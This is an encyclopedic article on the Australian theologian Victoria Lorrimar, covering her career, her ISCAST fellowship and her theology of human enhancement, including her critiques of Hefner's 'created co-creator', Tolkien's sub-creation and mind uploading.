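# Victoria Lorrimar's career and theology of human enhancement

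## Education, academic posts and the ISCAST fellowship

Victoria Lorrimar is an Australian theologian who studies technologies that alter human beings and what they mean for the Christian understanding of the human person. Her first degree was in genetics and biochemistry, and her doctorate was in theology. She now directs the Centre for Technology and Human Futures at the University of Notre Dame Australia, a Catholic university. Cambridge University Press has published her two books, one on human enhancement (2022) and one on science fiction (2025).

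Human enhancement is the use of technology to extend human capacities, such as memory, strength or lifespan, beyond what healing requires. A drug that slows memory loss in a patient with dementia is treatment, but using it to sharpen a healthy student's memory would be enhancement. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since gene editing to lower the risk of disease could also count as preventive medicine. In *Technology can now ‘enhance’ humanity*, an opinion article for church readers, Lorrimar cites a 2016 North American study that asked people about three imagined enhancements: this kind of gene editing, brain implants to improve thinking, and synthetic blood to improve physical performance. The more religious respondents, most of them Christians, rejected these proposals more strongly than the less religious did, and people who objected spoke of "meddling with nature". In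 Journey Online's *God and human enhancement technology*, Lorrimar remarked that a book that began from the charge that enhancers are "playing God" "would be a quick read". She thinks the charge often comes from fear and closes the discussion too early.

Transhumanism is a family of movements that favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. It is often confused with enhancement, which is a person's use of a particular technology and doesn't require a view about the future such technologies should bring about. Someone can welcome a memory drug, for example, and reject transhumanism entirely.

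Theological anthropology is the part of theology that asks what a human being is in relation to God and the rest of creation. Human enhancement challenges it because Christians who believe that God made human beings have to work out how much of human nature, if any, is open to redesign. Lorrimar addresses that question within science and religion, the academic field that studies how scientific and religious thought relate to each other. More than half of her research articles have appeared in two of the field's journals, *Zygon* and *Theology and Science*.

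### Training in Perth and Oxford

Lorrimar comes from Perth and has a Bachelor of Science with honours from the University of Western Australia, according to her University of Queensland profile. She said in an account for Trinity College Queensland, where she later taught, that a short time in the laboratory persuaded her she could explore the bigger questions better as a theologian.

She kept working in science while she studied for a Master of Divinity, a graduate theology degree that many clergy take. She studied at Vose Seminary in Perth, an affiliate of the Australian College of Theology, which awards the degree. She worked first for the Western Australian Government on science and innovation, and later in private research on neurodegenerative disorders such as Alzheimer's, in which nerve cells gradually die. According to her author profile at The Conversation, the government work covered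 policy and project management, and the later work was partly clinical. She also did some adjunct (casual) teaching in systematic theology, Christian ethics and church history.

Lorrimar has a first degree in science and did some years of applied work, but she was not a research scientist, and her publications since then have been theological, dealing with doctrine, method and imagination. She says that working among scientists and policy staff convinced her that theology and the wider humanities had a good deal to offer public understanding and ethical reflection, and that she then looked for a way to combine them with science.

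She found it at Oxford, in a doctorate under Alister McGrath, a theologian who had earlier taken a doctorate of his own in molecular biophysics. Her student page at the University of Oxford gives the thesis title as *Enhancing Humanity: Co-Creation and the Imagination*. Its subject was a group of theologies that describe humans as co-creators with God, and whether they can help Christians think about enhancement. Lorrimar also taught on the undergraduate paper in "God, Christ and Salvation". She completed the doctorate in 2018. (Some profiles list it as a PhD and others as a DPhil, which is Oxford's name for the same degree.)

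### Posts in Brisbane and at Notre Dame

In July 2018 Lorrimar moved to Brisbane to become Lecturer in Systematic Theology at Trinity College Queensland, a theological college. She held the post until 2022. Systematic theologians set out the main Christian doctrines, such as creation, Christ, salvation and the last things, and ask whether they are consistent with one another. Enhancement interests them partly because a change in one doctrine tends to affect the others, so a claim about what technology may do to the body soon becomes a claim about creation or resurrection as well. Some of Trinity's students are preparing for service in a church or workplace, and many others, according to the college's *Meet the Team*, are lifelong learners who want to understand their faith better.

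Lorrimar was also academic dean at Trinity. IxTheo, a German index of theological literature, lists her in 2022 as both lecturer and academic dean, citing Trinity's staff page as of 1 July 2022. The author note under her article on enhancement gives the same two titles. The later biography at the University of Notre Dame Australia mentions only the lectureship. The deanship seems well supported for at least 2022, but its starting date is unclear.

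From 2018 to 2022, alongside her job at Trinity in Brisbane, she held an Honorary Research Fellowship at the University of Queensland's Institute for the Advanced Study of the Humanities. Honorary fellowships are generally unpaid. At some point she also received the Winifred Merritt Research Fellowship of the Australian College of Theology.

In 2023 Lorrimar returned to Western Australia as a research fellow at the University of Notre Dame Australia. She is now an associate professor and Senior Research Fellow in its Institute for Ethics and Society, where she convenes the research area on religion, culture and society, according to the university's *Our people*. She became director of the university's Centre for Technology and Human Futures when it opened on 12 March 2026, according to *Notre Dame officially launches Centre for Technology and Human Futures* (University of Notre Dame Australia,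 2026). The centre studies AI and other emerging technologies through philosophy, theology, ethics and social science. Its launch partner was the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good at the University of Notre Dame in the United States.

Six months later, the Australian Research Council, a federal research funding body, awarded Lorrimar her largest grant, a Future Fellowship worth $1,148,446 over four years, according to the University of Notre Dame Australia's *Notre Dame awarded ARC Future Fellowship to explore how AI impacts spirituality* (2026). The project will use surveys, interviews and ethnography (close observation of people in their ordinary settings) to find out which Australians turn to generative AI for spiritual guidance, how they use it and how it affects them. It will look for benefits, such as a stronger sense of purpose or belonging, and harms, such as misinformation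 and extreme beliefs.

Lorrimar leads two other projects on similar themes at the University of Notre Dame Australia's Centre for Technology and Human Futures. One, on generative AI and the search for meaning, has funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and two Zurich research bodies. She leads the other, a study of everyday "biohackers", with the sociologist and theologian Stephen Bullivant. Biohackers experiment on their own bodies in the hope of improving them. The John Templeton Foundation has given the study $370,000.

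The new projects are quite a change of method for Lorrimar, whose thesis and 2022 book are based on texts and ideas. Lorrimar will now have to ask people what they are doing, and their answers may not fit the categories theologians have brought to the subject. The Future Fellowship dates only from September 2026, so it will be some time before anyone can tell.

### ISCAST

Lorrimar is also a fellow of ISCAST, the Institute for the Study of Christianity in an Age of Science and Technology, which describes itself as the oldest and largest science and religion organisation in Australia. It grew out of the Research Scientists' Christian Fellowship and took its present name in 1987. Most of its early members were Protestant evangelicals in the physical sciences who wanted to show that science and Christian faith need not conflict. Catholic and Orthodox members joined later, as did specialists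 in medicine, ecology, philosophy and theology. ISCAST runs conferences, publishes an online journal and sends speakers to schools and churches.

An ISCAST fellowship is closer to senior membership of a learned society, with a religious condition attached, than to a university fellowship, which is usually a research job or a prize. The board appoints fellows on application or by invitation. Candidates need a higher degree, or professional or teaching experience in a relevant field, and they submit a CV and an affirmation of their faith and their agreement with ISCAST's vision, mission and core values. Those values include a commitment to rigorous science and to the gospel as outlined in the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. Fellows must be able to go on making the affirmation for as long as they hold the title. In return, they write, lecture and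 lead discussions for the organisation. Lorrimar's fellowship is therefore evidence of her beliefs as well as her expertise. She writes about enhancement as a Christian who accepts mainstream science.

The earliest firm date for Lorrimar's ISCAST fellowship is 2023, when she sat on a panel about the human future at an ISCAST conference. The organisers introduced her as a fellow in ISCAST's *Transhumanism, AI, Future Technologies, and Christianity*. She probably became a fellow a little earlier, before her move to Notre Dame, because an author note lists her as both academic dean at Trinity and an ISCAST fellow.

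One source seems to suggest otherwise. She spoke in an online series in October 2022, and her biography in ISCAST's *Conversations 2022 Series 2* doesn't mention the fellowship, although three other speakers are identified there as fellows. But the omission is weak evidence, because the biography is almost word for word the one she had used at The Conversation before her first book came out in April 2022, and someone may have pasted in the old text.

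In the talk, "Spiritual Technologies: Can Faith and Morality Be Enhanced?", Lorrimar set out to examine an argument by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They claim that evolution gave humans a moral psychology unsuited to crowded, technologically powerful societies, and that moral education has had only limited success in correcting it. They conclude that people will need biomedical means of improving their moral character to avoid a global environmental catastrophe. The talk also covered drugs and neural devices that might produce or deepen spiritual experience. Lorrimar's interest in technology and spiritual life, now a theme of her funded projects, predates her arrival at Notre Dame.

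### Publications and broadcasting

Lorrimar's earliest published work is about the American theologian Stanley Hauerwas, not technology. Hauerwas argues that Christian ethics starts from the church, a community that forms people's character through its practices and its story about Jesus. He gives much less weight to rules for individual decisions. Her article "Church and Christ in the Work of Stanley Hauerwas" appeared in the journal *Ecclesiology* in 2015. She gave conference papers on his account of Christ in Sydney that year and on his account of salvation in Durham in 2016. A chapter on Hauerwas came out in 2020, but it belongs with the early work because she had listed it as forthcoming when she was a student at Oxford.

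Hauerwas is a leading figure in postliberal theology, which holds that Christian belief makes sense within the life of the church and needs no foundation in neutral, universal reason. Lorrimar still listed postliberal theology among her interests after she had turned to science. Postliberal theology may have influenced her 2020 article in *Zygon*, "Science and Religion: Moving Beyond the Credibility Strategy", since postliberals have little reason to use science to make theology credible.

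Lorrimar's publications reflect her turn to enhancement from 2017. That year she published two articles and a chapter on co-creation, chiefly on the American theologian Philip Hefner, whose phrase "created co-creator" describes humans as created by God and helping to shape the continuing creation. She published an article on radical life extension in 2018 and one in 2019 on mind uploading, the imagined copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

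In the same two years, Lorrimar guest-edited two special journal issues with the theologian Michael Burdett. The 2018 issue of *Theology and Science* dealt with biotechnological enhancement and the *imago Dei*, the biblical claim that humans are made in the image of God. The 2019 issue of *Studies in Christian Ethics* collected theological reflections on biotechnological enhancement more broadly, including "Creatures Bound for Glory", an article Lorrimar and Burdett wrote together. By the end of her doctorate, she was therefore helping to organise the debate as well as contributing to it.

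Lorrimar published two book chapters in 2021, one on the future of humanity and the other on enhancement and Christian perfection. Her first book, *Human Technological Enhancement and Theological Anthropology* (2022), grew out of the concerns of her thesis. By then she was giving more attention to literature, and in the same year she published an article on what the Inklings, the Oxford circle of C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien, might offer to science and religion, and a chapter on Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. Her second book, *Science Fiction and Christian Theology*, appeared online on 6 May 2025 in a Cambridge series of short introductions.

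Between 2018 and 2021 she also appeared three times as a panellist on *God Forbid*, ABC Radio National's religion programme, discussing artificial intelligence, how people know what they know, and whether anyone should want to live forever. In 2026 she gave the Mary Aikenhead Oration at Australian Catholic University in North Sydney, on AI and what it means to be human. Catholic Religious Australia's *AI poses questions on what it means to be human* describes the oration at length.

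## Humans as co-creators: the doctorate and the 2022 book

In both her doctorate and her first book, Lorrimar starts by asking what account of human creativity would help Christians judge enhancement. On her student page at the University of Oxford, she planned to compare the co-creation theologies by their epistemologies, meaning their views of how people come to know things, and to find out whether giving the imagination more weight would improve them. Her working title included the phrase "the imagination", which she changed to "the moral imagination" in the version Oxford now holds, *Enhancing humanity* (2019). The added word fits her argument, since she is mostly interested in imagination as part of how people judge right and wrong.

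Lorrimar set two requirements for any theology meant to contribute to the public debate about enhancement. It must be based on an understanding of the science and technology, and it must include a serious account of the imagination, because transhumanists develop and spread their visions of the future partly through science fiction. Philip Hefner's theology of the created co-creator handles science well but, in her view, handles imagination badly. J. R. R. Tolkien's idea of "sub-creation", the human making of imaginary worlds, offers much on imagination, but Tolkien distrusted technology too much for the idea to be useful on its own. Lorrimar ended the thesis with a sketch of a theology that would combine the two, and the book follows the same plan, moving from Hefner to Tolkien to a synthesis.

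### Hefner's created co-creator

Hefner, who taught systematic theology at the Lutheran School of Theology at Chicago and edited *Zygon* until 2008, gave the fullest account of his idea in *The Human Factor* (1993). He began with the word "created". Humans did not put themselves into the evolutionary process and do not choose their genes. Hefner concluded that they belong among the other creatures and are not superior to them. He thought his culture had talked too much about humans as nature's stewards or masters and too little about their kinship with it.

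The "co-creator" half of the phrase is about freedom. Hefner held that evolution has produced a creature with both a genetic and a cultural inheritance, which meet in the central nervous system. Human genes allow very flexible behaviour, which he saw as the biological root of freedom. He saw this freedom more as a predicament than as liberty, because humans have to act and to tell stories that explain and justify their actions. One of his examples was the decision whether to prolong a parent's life with medical treatment. Biology doesn't settle the matter, and whatever the family decides, they will rely on some story about what they owe, such as the commandment to honour one's parents.

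Hefner held that God wills humans to use this freedom to bring about the future "most wholesome for the nature that has birthed us". "Nature" covers the human genetic inheritance, the whole human community and the ecosystems to which people belong, so a co-creator who served only human interests would not fulfil this purpose. Hefner likewise interpreted the *imago Dei* as the ability of humans to carry grace to the rest of creation. In his account, humans remain dependent on God, and their creativity derives from God's.

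Theologians found this useful in the 1990s because biotechnology had raised the awkward question of what right humans have to rewrite the DNA of other living things. Critics, many of them not religious, accused scientists of "playing God". Ron Cole-Turner, a theologian who reviewed Lorrimar's book for *Zygon* in 2023, recalls that theologians could use Hefner's phrase to describe genetic engineering as something God meant humans to do, provided they did it for good ends. The theologian Ted Peters built on the idea in his account of human freedom, and Cole-Turner appealed to human co-creativity in a cautiously optimistic response to genetic enhancement.

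However, permission to alter crops and bacteria doesn't obviously extend to altering oneself. When theologians began to consider altering humans, they had to ask whether the created co-creator had become, as Cole-Turner puts it, a "created self-creator".

### Lakatos and the nine hypotheses

Hefner wanted the created co-creator to be more than an attractive image, and in *Theology's Truth and Scientific Formulation* (1988) he had already presented it as a theory, drawing on the philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos. Popper counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be false. Lakatos thought this too simple, because scientists rarely give up a major theory over one awkward result, and they are often right not to.

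He described science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a hard core, a basic idea that its supporters agree not to test directly. Around it they build a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they test and can revise when results contradict them. The usual example is Newton's physics. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, they kept Newton's laws (the hard core) and changed an assumption in the belt, the number of planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. A programme that keeps producing such discoveries is progressive. If its supporters only revise the belt to accommodate each failure, it is degenerating, and scientists eventually leave it.

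Lakatos's model appeals to theologians because it doesn't require direct tests of a programme's hard core, and nobody can run an experiment on whether God made humans for a purpose. Nancey Murphy pointed out in *Acceptability Criteria for Work in Theology and Science* that a programme in theology must still lead to the prediction and discovery of new facts, just as one in physics must. Hefner relied heavily on her reading of Lakatos, although Murphy later gave up the model herself. He put his claim about God's created co-creators in the hard core, surrounded it with nine hypotheses, and said that these hypotheses were open to testing.

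Lorrimar (2017), in *The Scientific Character of Philip Hefner's "Created Co-Creator"*, took Hefner at his word and examined all nine of his hypotheses. She asked only what evidence could refute each one and did not consider whether Lakatos was right about science.

| Hefner's hypothesis, in brief | Could evidence refute it, on Lorrimar's assessment? |
|---|---|
| 1. Human structures and processes point to goals for human life | No. Biologists infer a protein's function from its structure, but not the purpose of a life |
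| 2. Human meaning lies in humans' place in nature and their contribution to it | No. Science can trace the effects of behaviour on nature, but not a duty to benefit it |
| 3. "Wholesomeness" is an unavoidable and useful standard for behaviour towards nature | No. It is hard to say what would count against it |
| 4. Nature is the medium of knowledge and of grace | No. Hefner would first need evidence that divine grace exists |
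| 5. Humans must act, and must tell stories that justify their acts | No. Psychologists support the part about stories, but the part about freedom goes beyond science |
| 6. Humans are a symbiosis of genes and culture | Yes, and the evidence supports it |
| 7. Humans must construct culture to interpret the world, guide behaviour and deal with their surroundings | Yes, and nothing so far refutes it |
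| 8. Human decisions are now critical to the planet's systems | Yes, and climate research supports it |
| 9. Myth and ritual were necessary for culture to do its evolutionary work | No. Hefner himself called it untestable |

Hypothesis 6 can be properly tested. If genes and culture have evolved together, long-standing customs should have left traces in human DNA. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but in some human populations, mutations that preserve this ability have become steadily more common since people began to keep animals. If geneticists had found these mutations to be just as common among peoples with no history of dairying, Hefner would have lost his best example. If every other example had also failed, he would have had to rewrite the hypothesis or drop it.

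The evidence supported him instead, and Lorrimar lists other cases. In West Africa, for instance, the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria, is more common where people farm yams. But she notes, citing the biologist Kevin Laland and colleagues, that the direct pressure on the genes comes from the standing water, not from the farming itself.

Hypothesis 7 seems less testable than Lorrimar judges. She proposes that finding a group of humans who could interpret their world and guide their behaviour without any identifiable culture would refute it. No one has found such a group. But Hefner described culture as the system of information that does these things, so an anthropologist who met people doing them would probably say that they had a culture. If so, the hypothesis is irrefutable by definition, and the number of testable hypotheses falls from three to two.

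Hypothesis 3 fails more plainly. Hefner thought people could settle what "wholesome" means by consensus, and Lorrimar replies that even scientists have agreed on things that turned out to be wrong. She wonders what would count as a refutation, and whether someone would have to find a different standard that worked equally well. She raises a related problem with hypothesis 2, asking how anyone should choose when the interests of different parts of nature conflict. These problems are serious for Hefner because co-creators are meant to judge which future to aim for by its wholesomeness.

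Even the successes do little to support the hard core, Hefner's claim about God. What geneticists have found about milk and malaria supports gene-culture evolution, but an atheist can accept all of it without believing that God had any part in it. Hefner's own list of "novel facts" has a similar weakness. It includes his new readings of original sin and the atonement, which satisfy his definition, though Lorrimar doubts that they are truly new. Even if they are, a new interpretation of a doctrine is not a discovery in the way that Neptune was.

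She concluded that three testable hypotheses out of nine "hardly constitutes a successful Lakatosian research programme". She didn't think this ruined the theology. Most of what Hefner wrote is compatible with current science, and in her view his theology is richer for including beliefs that science could never supply. His mistake was giving the impression that he could do without them. Hefner seems to have moved in the same direction. By 2004 he was calling the created co-creator a "diagnostic idea" that interprets ordinary experience, and in a 2015 review of his career he no longer mentioned Lakatos or falsification.

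Lorrimar's other article of that year, *Are Scientific Research Programmes Applicable to Theology?* (2017), examines whether Hefner's method is sound, a question she had set aside in *Zygon*. Critics had complained that Lakatos relied on a tidied-up history of science, and that his rules could lead scientists to abandon a good theory too early. Lorrimar found that Hefner neither answered these critics nor changed his method enough to avoid their objections. She also asked what happens to truth when theologians follow Lakatos in judging a doctrine by its fruitfulness. This seems the deeper objection, because scholars can work productively on a false idea for a century, and most Christians who say that God created the world mean that this is true, not that believing it leads to further research.

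### Why imagination matters

In the thesis, Lorrimar traced Hefner's weakness to his predecessors in science and religion, from whom he had inherited "an overly rational epistemology". Many of them had tried to win academic respect for theology by borrowing scientific methods. Hefner wrote a lot about stories and myths, as hypotheses 5 and 9 show, but he treated them mainly as things for evolutionary theory to explain. Cole-Turner agrees that Hefner and his contemporaries drew theological insight from science and technology and generally left out works of the imagination.

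Lorrimar's argument that this matters for ethics relies a good deal on the philosopher Mark Johnson, who draws on cognitive science. In *Does an Inkling Belong in Science and Religion?*, Lorrimar (2022) quotes his view that moral reasoning is "basically an imaginative activity". On this account, people compare a new case with typical examples they already have in mind and see it through a metaphor or frame, rather than simply applying rules to bare facts. They also need imagination to notice what is morally relevant, understand how others experience the situation, and think of courses of action that nobody has yet suggested.

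The two descriptions of genetic engineering show how framing can change the questions people ask. Someone who hears that a scientist is "playing God" thinks first of trespass and is likely to ask how to stop it, while someone who hears the same experiment described as "co-creation" is more likely to ask what it is for. Lorrimar suggests that people might try changing some of their metaphors to see how this affects their moral reasoning. This is a modest but good proposal, because people who have only ever used one frame may not know they are using it.

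### How human creativity depends on God's

For the theological half of her argument, Lorrimar turned to the Inklings, especially Tolkien. Her 2022 article is mostly about a less famous member of the group, Owen Barfield, a solicitor who wrote on language and the history of consciousness. Barfield believed that words once had a single meaning that later split into several. For example, the Greek *pneuma* originally had one undivided meaning, which translators now render as "breath", "wind" or "spirit". Tolkien told C. S. Lewis that the idea had changed his whole outlook.

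A very similar idea appears in Tolkien's poem "Mythopoeia", where he compares human making to the splintering of light into many colours. On the reading Lorrimar adopts, a writer who invents a world passes on a little of God's truth in another colour and is not a second source of light. She also cites the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who called the imagination at work in ordinary perception "a repetition in the finite mind of the eternal act of creation". Both men thought humans can create because God does, and that human creations are always secondary.

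Tolkien called this sub-creation, and Cole-Turner notes that the prefix stresses how small the human contribution is beside God's. In the book, Lorrimar quotes Gregory Peterson, who writes on science and religion, to distinguish Tolkien's sub-creator from Hefner's co-creator. A sub-creator works on something God has already thought out, whereas a co-creator faces an open future and shares responsibility for it.

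Theologians who wrote about creativity had nearly always written about art. Lorrimar included technology, so that an engineer's work, like a poet's, can be a proper use of a God-given capacity. Tolkien would have been reluctant to agree, since he generally associated a passion for machines with the loss of virtue. In *The Lord of the Rings*, for example, the wizard Saruman fells a forest to feed his furnaces. So Lorrimar couldn't simply replace Hefner with Tolkien. She needed both Hefner's confidence that technology has a place in God's purposes and Tolkien's sense of how makers go wrong.

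She calls the result "moral co-creation" and summarises it in ten commitments. Several are recognisably Hefner's: humans are products of evolution, scientific findings deserve respect, and technology is a legitimate use of human creativity. Tolkien's influence is clearer in the commitments that human creativity is modelled on God's and that humans are storytellers at heart. Others concern the body's part in thinking and how people acquire a moral imagination. To help form that imagination, Lorrimar wants a wider range of stories than transhumanists usually tell, and she draws on disability studies and Afrofuturism, a tradition of science fiction and art about Black futures. This seems wise because people tend to base their idea of an ideal human being on themselves.

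Under this proposal, a Christian can no longer object to an enhancement just because humans made it, so the charge of playing God is much weaker. At the time of the book's launch, Lorrimar asked in Journey Online what place technology might have "in God's ongoing project of creation". A Christian who starts from that question has to consider an enhancement's purposes, including what picture of a good life makes it attractive and what sort of people its users will become. Lorrimar also thinks Christians can reclaim part of the transhumanists' longing to go beyond present limits, which many believers would dismiss as pride.

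### Reviews, and a test of the proposal

The publisher's page for Lorrimar's 2022 book quotes three favourable reviews. Joseph Vukov, in *Metascience*, thought anyone working on the theology of enhancement would have to grapple with her position. Joyanna Eisenberg, in *Reading Religion*, liked its "hopeful but appropriately cautionary tone", and Michael McCarthy, in *Studies in Christian Ethics*, called it a roadmap for other scholars. Because publishers choose such quotes to sell books, the quotes are weak evidence of what the reviewers thought overall.

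Cole-Turner's full review is more informative, though he is not detached, since Lorrimar discusses his work at some length. He calls the book the best study so far of the created co-creator, and its use of Tolkien perhaps its most original contribution. His main complaint is that she says too little about self-creation, the question of whether God intends humans to remake themselves. This is a fair criticism of a book about enhancement. The book is also hard for non-specialists to read. It still resembles a thesis, with a bibliography of nearly forty pages, and Lorrimar doesn't reach her own model until page 217.

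The model offers limited help with particular choices. If a healthy student were considering a memory drug, Lorrimar would want her to examine the story that makes it appealing, rather than simply tell her that it is unnatural. Perhaps the student sees her education as a race and would want the drug less if she pictured her education differently. A list of permitted drugs wouldn't give her this help. But two thoughtful Christians could both do this and reach opposite conclusions, and the appeal to imagination wouldn't show which of them was right.

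Lorrimar began by observing that transhumanists are good at imagining futures, so imagination alone can't be enough to tell a good vision from a bad one. Barfield, as Lorrimar reports, held that imagination and goodness are related but not the same, and Cole-Turner points out that human imagination can also inspire greed and destruction. People need a further standard, which in Lorrimar's theology has to come from Christian belief and practice.

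Her firmest limits do come from there. One of the ten commitments is that technology must not treat the rest of nature as a mere instrument, which would presumably rule out an enhancement that depended on breeding animals for parts. That is a definite answer, but it follows from a doctrine of creation and doesn't depend on imagination. It is also close to Hefner's standard of wholesomeness and, like that standard, gives no guidance on what to do when human and animal interests conflict.

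Lorrimar admits that her framework "does not produce quick or easy answers" about which enhancements to accept. Cole-Turner defends her, saying this doesn't mean there are no answers. He thinks any answer would have to come through the worship and habits of religious communities, if these shape enough people to affect the direction of technology. That could take generations, so a hospital ethics committee considering a request now would need other guidance.

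## The body, mind uploading and human flourishing

One of Lorrimar's ten commitments concerns the body's part in thinking. Mind uploading is harder to reconcile with this than other enhancements are, because some of its supporters hope to keep the mind and leave the body behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He proposed that a machine could read all the information in a brain's neurons, and that the copied mind could live on without ageing. Moravec took himself to be a pattern and a process, so he thought he would survive as long as the process continued, and he called the rest "mere jelly".

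Nobody is close to uploading a human mind. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano predicted in 2019 that it would take centuries, according to Eternity News' *How close are we to 'living forever' in digital form?* One team had needed almost ten years to map the brain of a roundworm, which has about 300 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. But feasibility doesn't much concern Lorrimar, who calls it "the least interesting thing" about such technologies in her 2025 book. She is more interested in what people must believe about human beings to find Moravec's offer appealing.

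### Why a warm welcome needs a body

Lorrimar (2019), in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, begins her case against Moravec with everyday phrases such as "a warm welcome", where "warm" means affectionate. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people associate affection with warmth because they get warmer when they hold each other, and that this association passes into their language. The same experience explains "the cold shoulder". Physical nearness gives English speakers another set of phrases, in which friends are "close" and an unhappy husband is "distant".

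Lakoff and Johnson think such metaphors shape thought as well as speech. Anyone who fills a glass sees the water rise as the amount increases, and so learns to connect "up" with "more". People then use that connection to think about things that have no height, such as careers and share prices. On this view, people form many of their abstract ideas by extending bodily ones, and they can understand each other's metaphors fairly easily because they have similar bodies and live in similar places.

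On uploading, Lorrimar argues that a mind that had never had a body, or had lost touch with the one it had, would lack the experiences that much human thinking rests on. It might reason very well and still not understand the world, or other people, as humans do. She doesn't claim that all metaphors have to be bodily, and she expects that people or machines may one day invent some with no physical side. The familiar metaphor of the mind as a computer already owes little to the body. She thinks it has misled people, because anyone who pictures the mind as software will tend to assume that the hardware doesn't affect it.

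She draws wider support from embodied cognition, research holding that thinking depends on the whole body and its surroundings, not just the brain. Researchers disagree about how. Some say only that human concepts depend on the systems people use to sense and move. Others say that direct interaction between body and environment explains much of what psychologists used to attribute to mental pictures of the world. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further and count some outside objects as part of the mind, so that a notebook could be part of a forgetful man's memory.

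The notebook argument is awkward for a critic of uploading, because if a mind can extend into paper, it is hard to see why it couldn't extend into a computer. Lorrimar acknowledges this, and cites Clark's view that the boundary between people and their tools has always been movable.

Her evidence from brain science is also weaker than it looks. She mentions scans showing that thinking involves several brain structures at once, rather than the separate compartments older theories predicted, and "mirror neurons", which respond both when a person moves and when that person sees someone else make the same movement. Both findings concern events inside the brain, which a complete copy of the brain would presumably reproduce. The argument from metaphor is stronger but also limited, since people blind from birth say "I see what you mean" and understand what they are saying. It seems that someone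 can learn a bodily metaphor from other people without having had the experience behind it.

### What if the upload has a simulated body?

Most advocates of uploading now answer all this by proposing to give the uploaded mind a body. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that it would need one, because so much human thought is about physical needs and desires, and he imagines a virtual "version 2.0". The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes simulated bodies that would feel just like ordinary ones. Something similar appears in "San Junipero", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which two women fall in love in a virtual seaside town and eventually settle there as uploads. They can dance and touch there, and would still understand a bodily metaphor such as "a warm welcome".

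Their life wouldn't be strictly disembodied. Computers would have to run the town, and they would use electricity and occasionally break down. The women would have exchanged one physical basis for another, and they would also have simulated arms and legs.

Lorrimar raises the objection herself, granting that an upload would at least remember having a body. She compares this with people who go deaf late in life and keep the speech patterns they learned while they could hear. But language keeps changing. "Swipe left" began as a finger movement on a phone screen and now means rejection. People with bodies will go on coining such phrases, and uploads living in other conditions might gradually lose track of them. In the 2025 book, Lorrimar finds an example in Charles Stross's novel *Glasshouse*, where a character in a simulated human body is surprised to learn that "my blood runs cold" describes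 a real sensation.

Her argument works well against Moravec, who expected simulated senses to be a temporary comfort for minds that would grow steadily less bodily. It doesn't show that Bostrom's uploads would be unable to think like humans, because a good enough simulation would give them all the experiences the metaphors depend on. Bostrom does concede her main premise in his reply, though, since he gives the upload a body so that its experience can be like a human being's.

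Engineers who could build a body without hunger or tiredness would probably do so, and people who had never been hungry or tired might find it harder to understand those who were. Uploading also raises the question of whether the copy would be the same person as the original, which no argument about metaphor can settle.

### Worship and resurrection

Lorrimar extends the argument to religion. Christians kneel, sing and eat bread together, and the philosopher James K. A. Smith argues that such practices train people's desires by drawing them bodily into a story. If so, a change of body would change worship. It would also change doctrine, because theologians use the same metaphors as everyone else. In the 2025 book, Lorrimar also cites the theologian Tobias Tanton in support. Tanton complains that his colleagues write as if they had access to pure reason, and argues that God's revelation has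 to reach people in a form that embodied minds can grasp.

Lorrimar says that a theological understanding of humanity doesn't prohibit mind uploading. She allows that uploaded minds might develop their own ways of believing and worshipping, and she wants theologians to be among the first to study them. She also points out that Christians already expect a drastic change of body. The apostle Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable, so the strangeness of uploading isn't enough reason to object to it.

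The 2025 book has more on eschatology, Christian teaching about the final future, including resurrection and the renewal of creation. Lorrimar compares contempt for "meat" bodies with gnosticism, an ancient outlook in which matter is evil and imprisons a good spirit. The biblical scholar N. T. Wright thinks many Christians have unknowingly absorbed a version of it, because they hope to leave the material world permanently when they die. He defends the resurrection of the body, which Christians affirm in the Apostles' Creed, and thinks that giving it up means denying that creation is good. Another New Testament scholar, Marcus Borg, held that Easter can be meaningful and even true without a physical resurrection, so Wright's argument won't persuade every Christian.

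The charge of gnosticism fits Moravec much better than Bostrom, who imagines uploads that can still enjoy food. Lorrimar also reports an objection that applies to both, from Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian who writes about computing. Herzfeld regards uploading as an attempt at immortality that doesn't need God to act. A better simulation wouldn't answer this objection, because Christians understand resurrection as something God gives.

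### Creatures bound for glory

Uploading is an extreme case of a broader disagreement about what a good human life is. In their 2019 article *Creatures Bound For Glory*, Burdett and Lorrimar argue that Christians have to hold on to two aims that writers on enhancement usually separate, creaturehood and deification. Creaturehood means living well as the kind of being God made, dependent on God and other creatures, and grateful for a life that is already good. Deification is the old Christian teaching that God, by grace, draws humans into God's own life, without making them gods in their own right.

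The transhumanist view of flourishing resembles deification without God. Bostrom thinks that human lifespans, intellects and emotions all need improvement, and Burdett and Lorrimar conclude that on his account nobody can properly flourish yet. They contrast transhumanists with a group they call secular humanists, including Leon Kass, Michael Sandel and Francis Fukuyama, who all sat on President George W. Bush's bioethics council. These writers defend something closer to creaturehood. Kass holds that much of what is best in people's lives, such as seriousness and the ties between parents and children, comes from their limits and mortality.

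The two sides disagree most clearly over life extension. Surveys show only modest interest in living much longer, which Bostrom attributes to people wrongly picturing the extra years as frail ones. Kass thinks even centuries of good health would be a loss if they removed the limits that give life its urgency. Lorrimar first compared the two sides in her 2018 article *Human Flourishing, Joy, and the Prospect of Radical Life Extension*. In 2020 she took the subject to a wider audience with an essay for ABC Religion and Ethics, "What hope? Dreams of immortality in the time of a pandemic". According to the Centre for Public Christianity's *Do you really want to live forever*, the *God Forbid* panel she joined soon afterwards discussed cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, and whether death matters to someone who believes in eternal life.

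Theologians divide in much the same way. Brent Waters wants to protect birth and mortality as marks of being a creature, whereas Hefner wrote that transhumanism partners with God in editing human biology. Burdett and Lorrimar think it is a mistake to emphasize either creaturehood or deification alone. A Christian who thinks only of creaturehood will tend to treat every limit as a gift, including some that people would be right to overcome, while one who thinks only of deification may come to see living people as merely unfinished.

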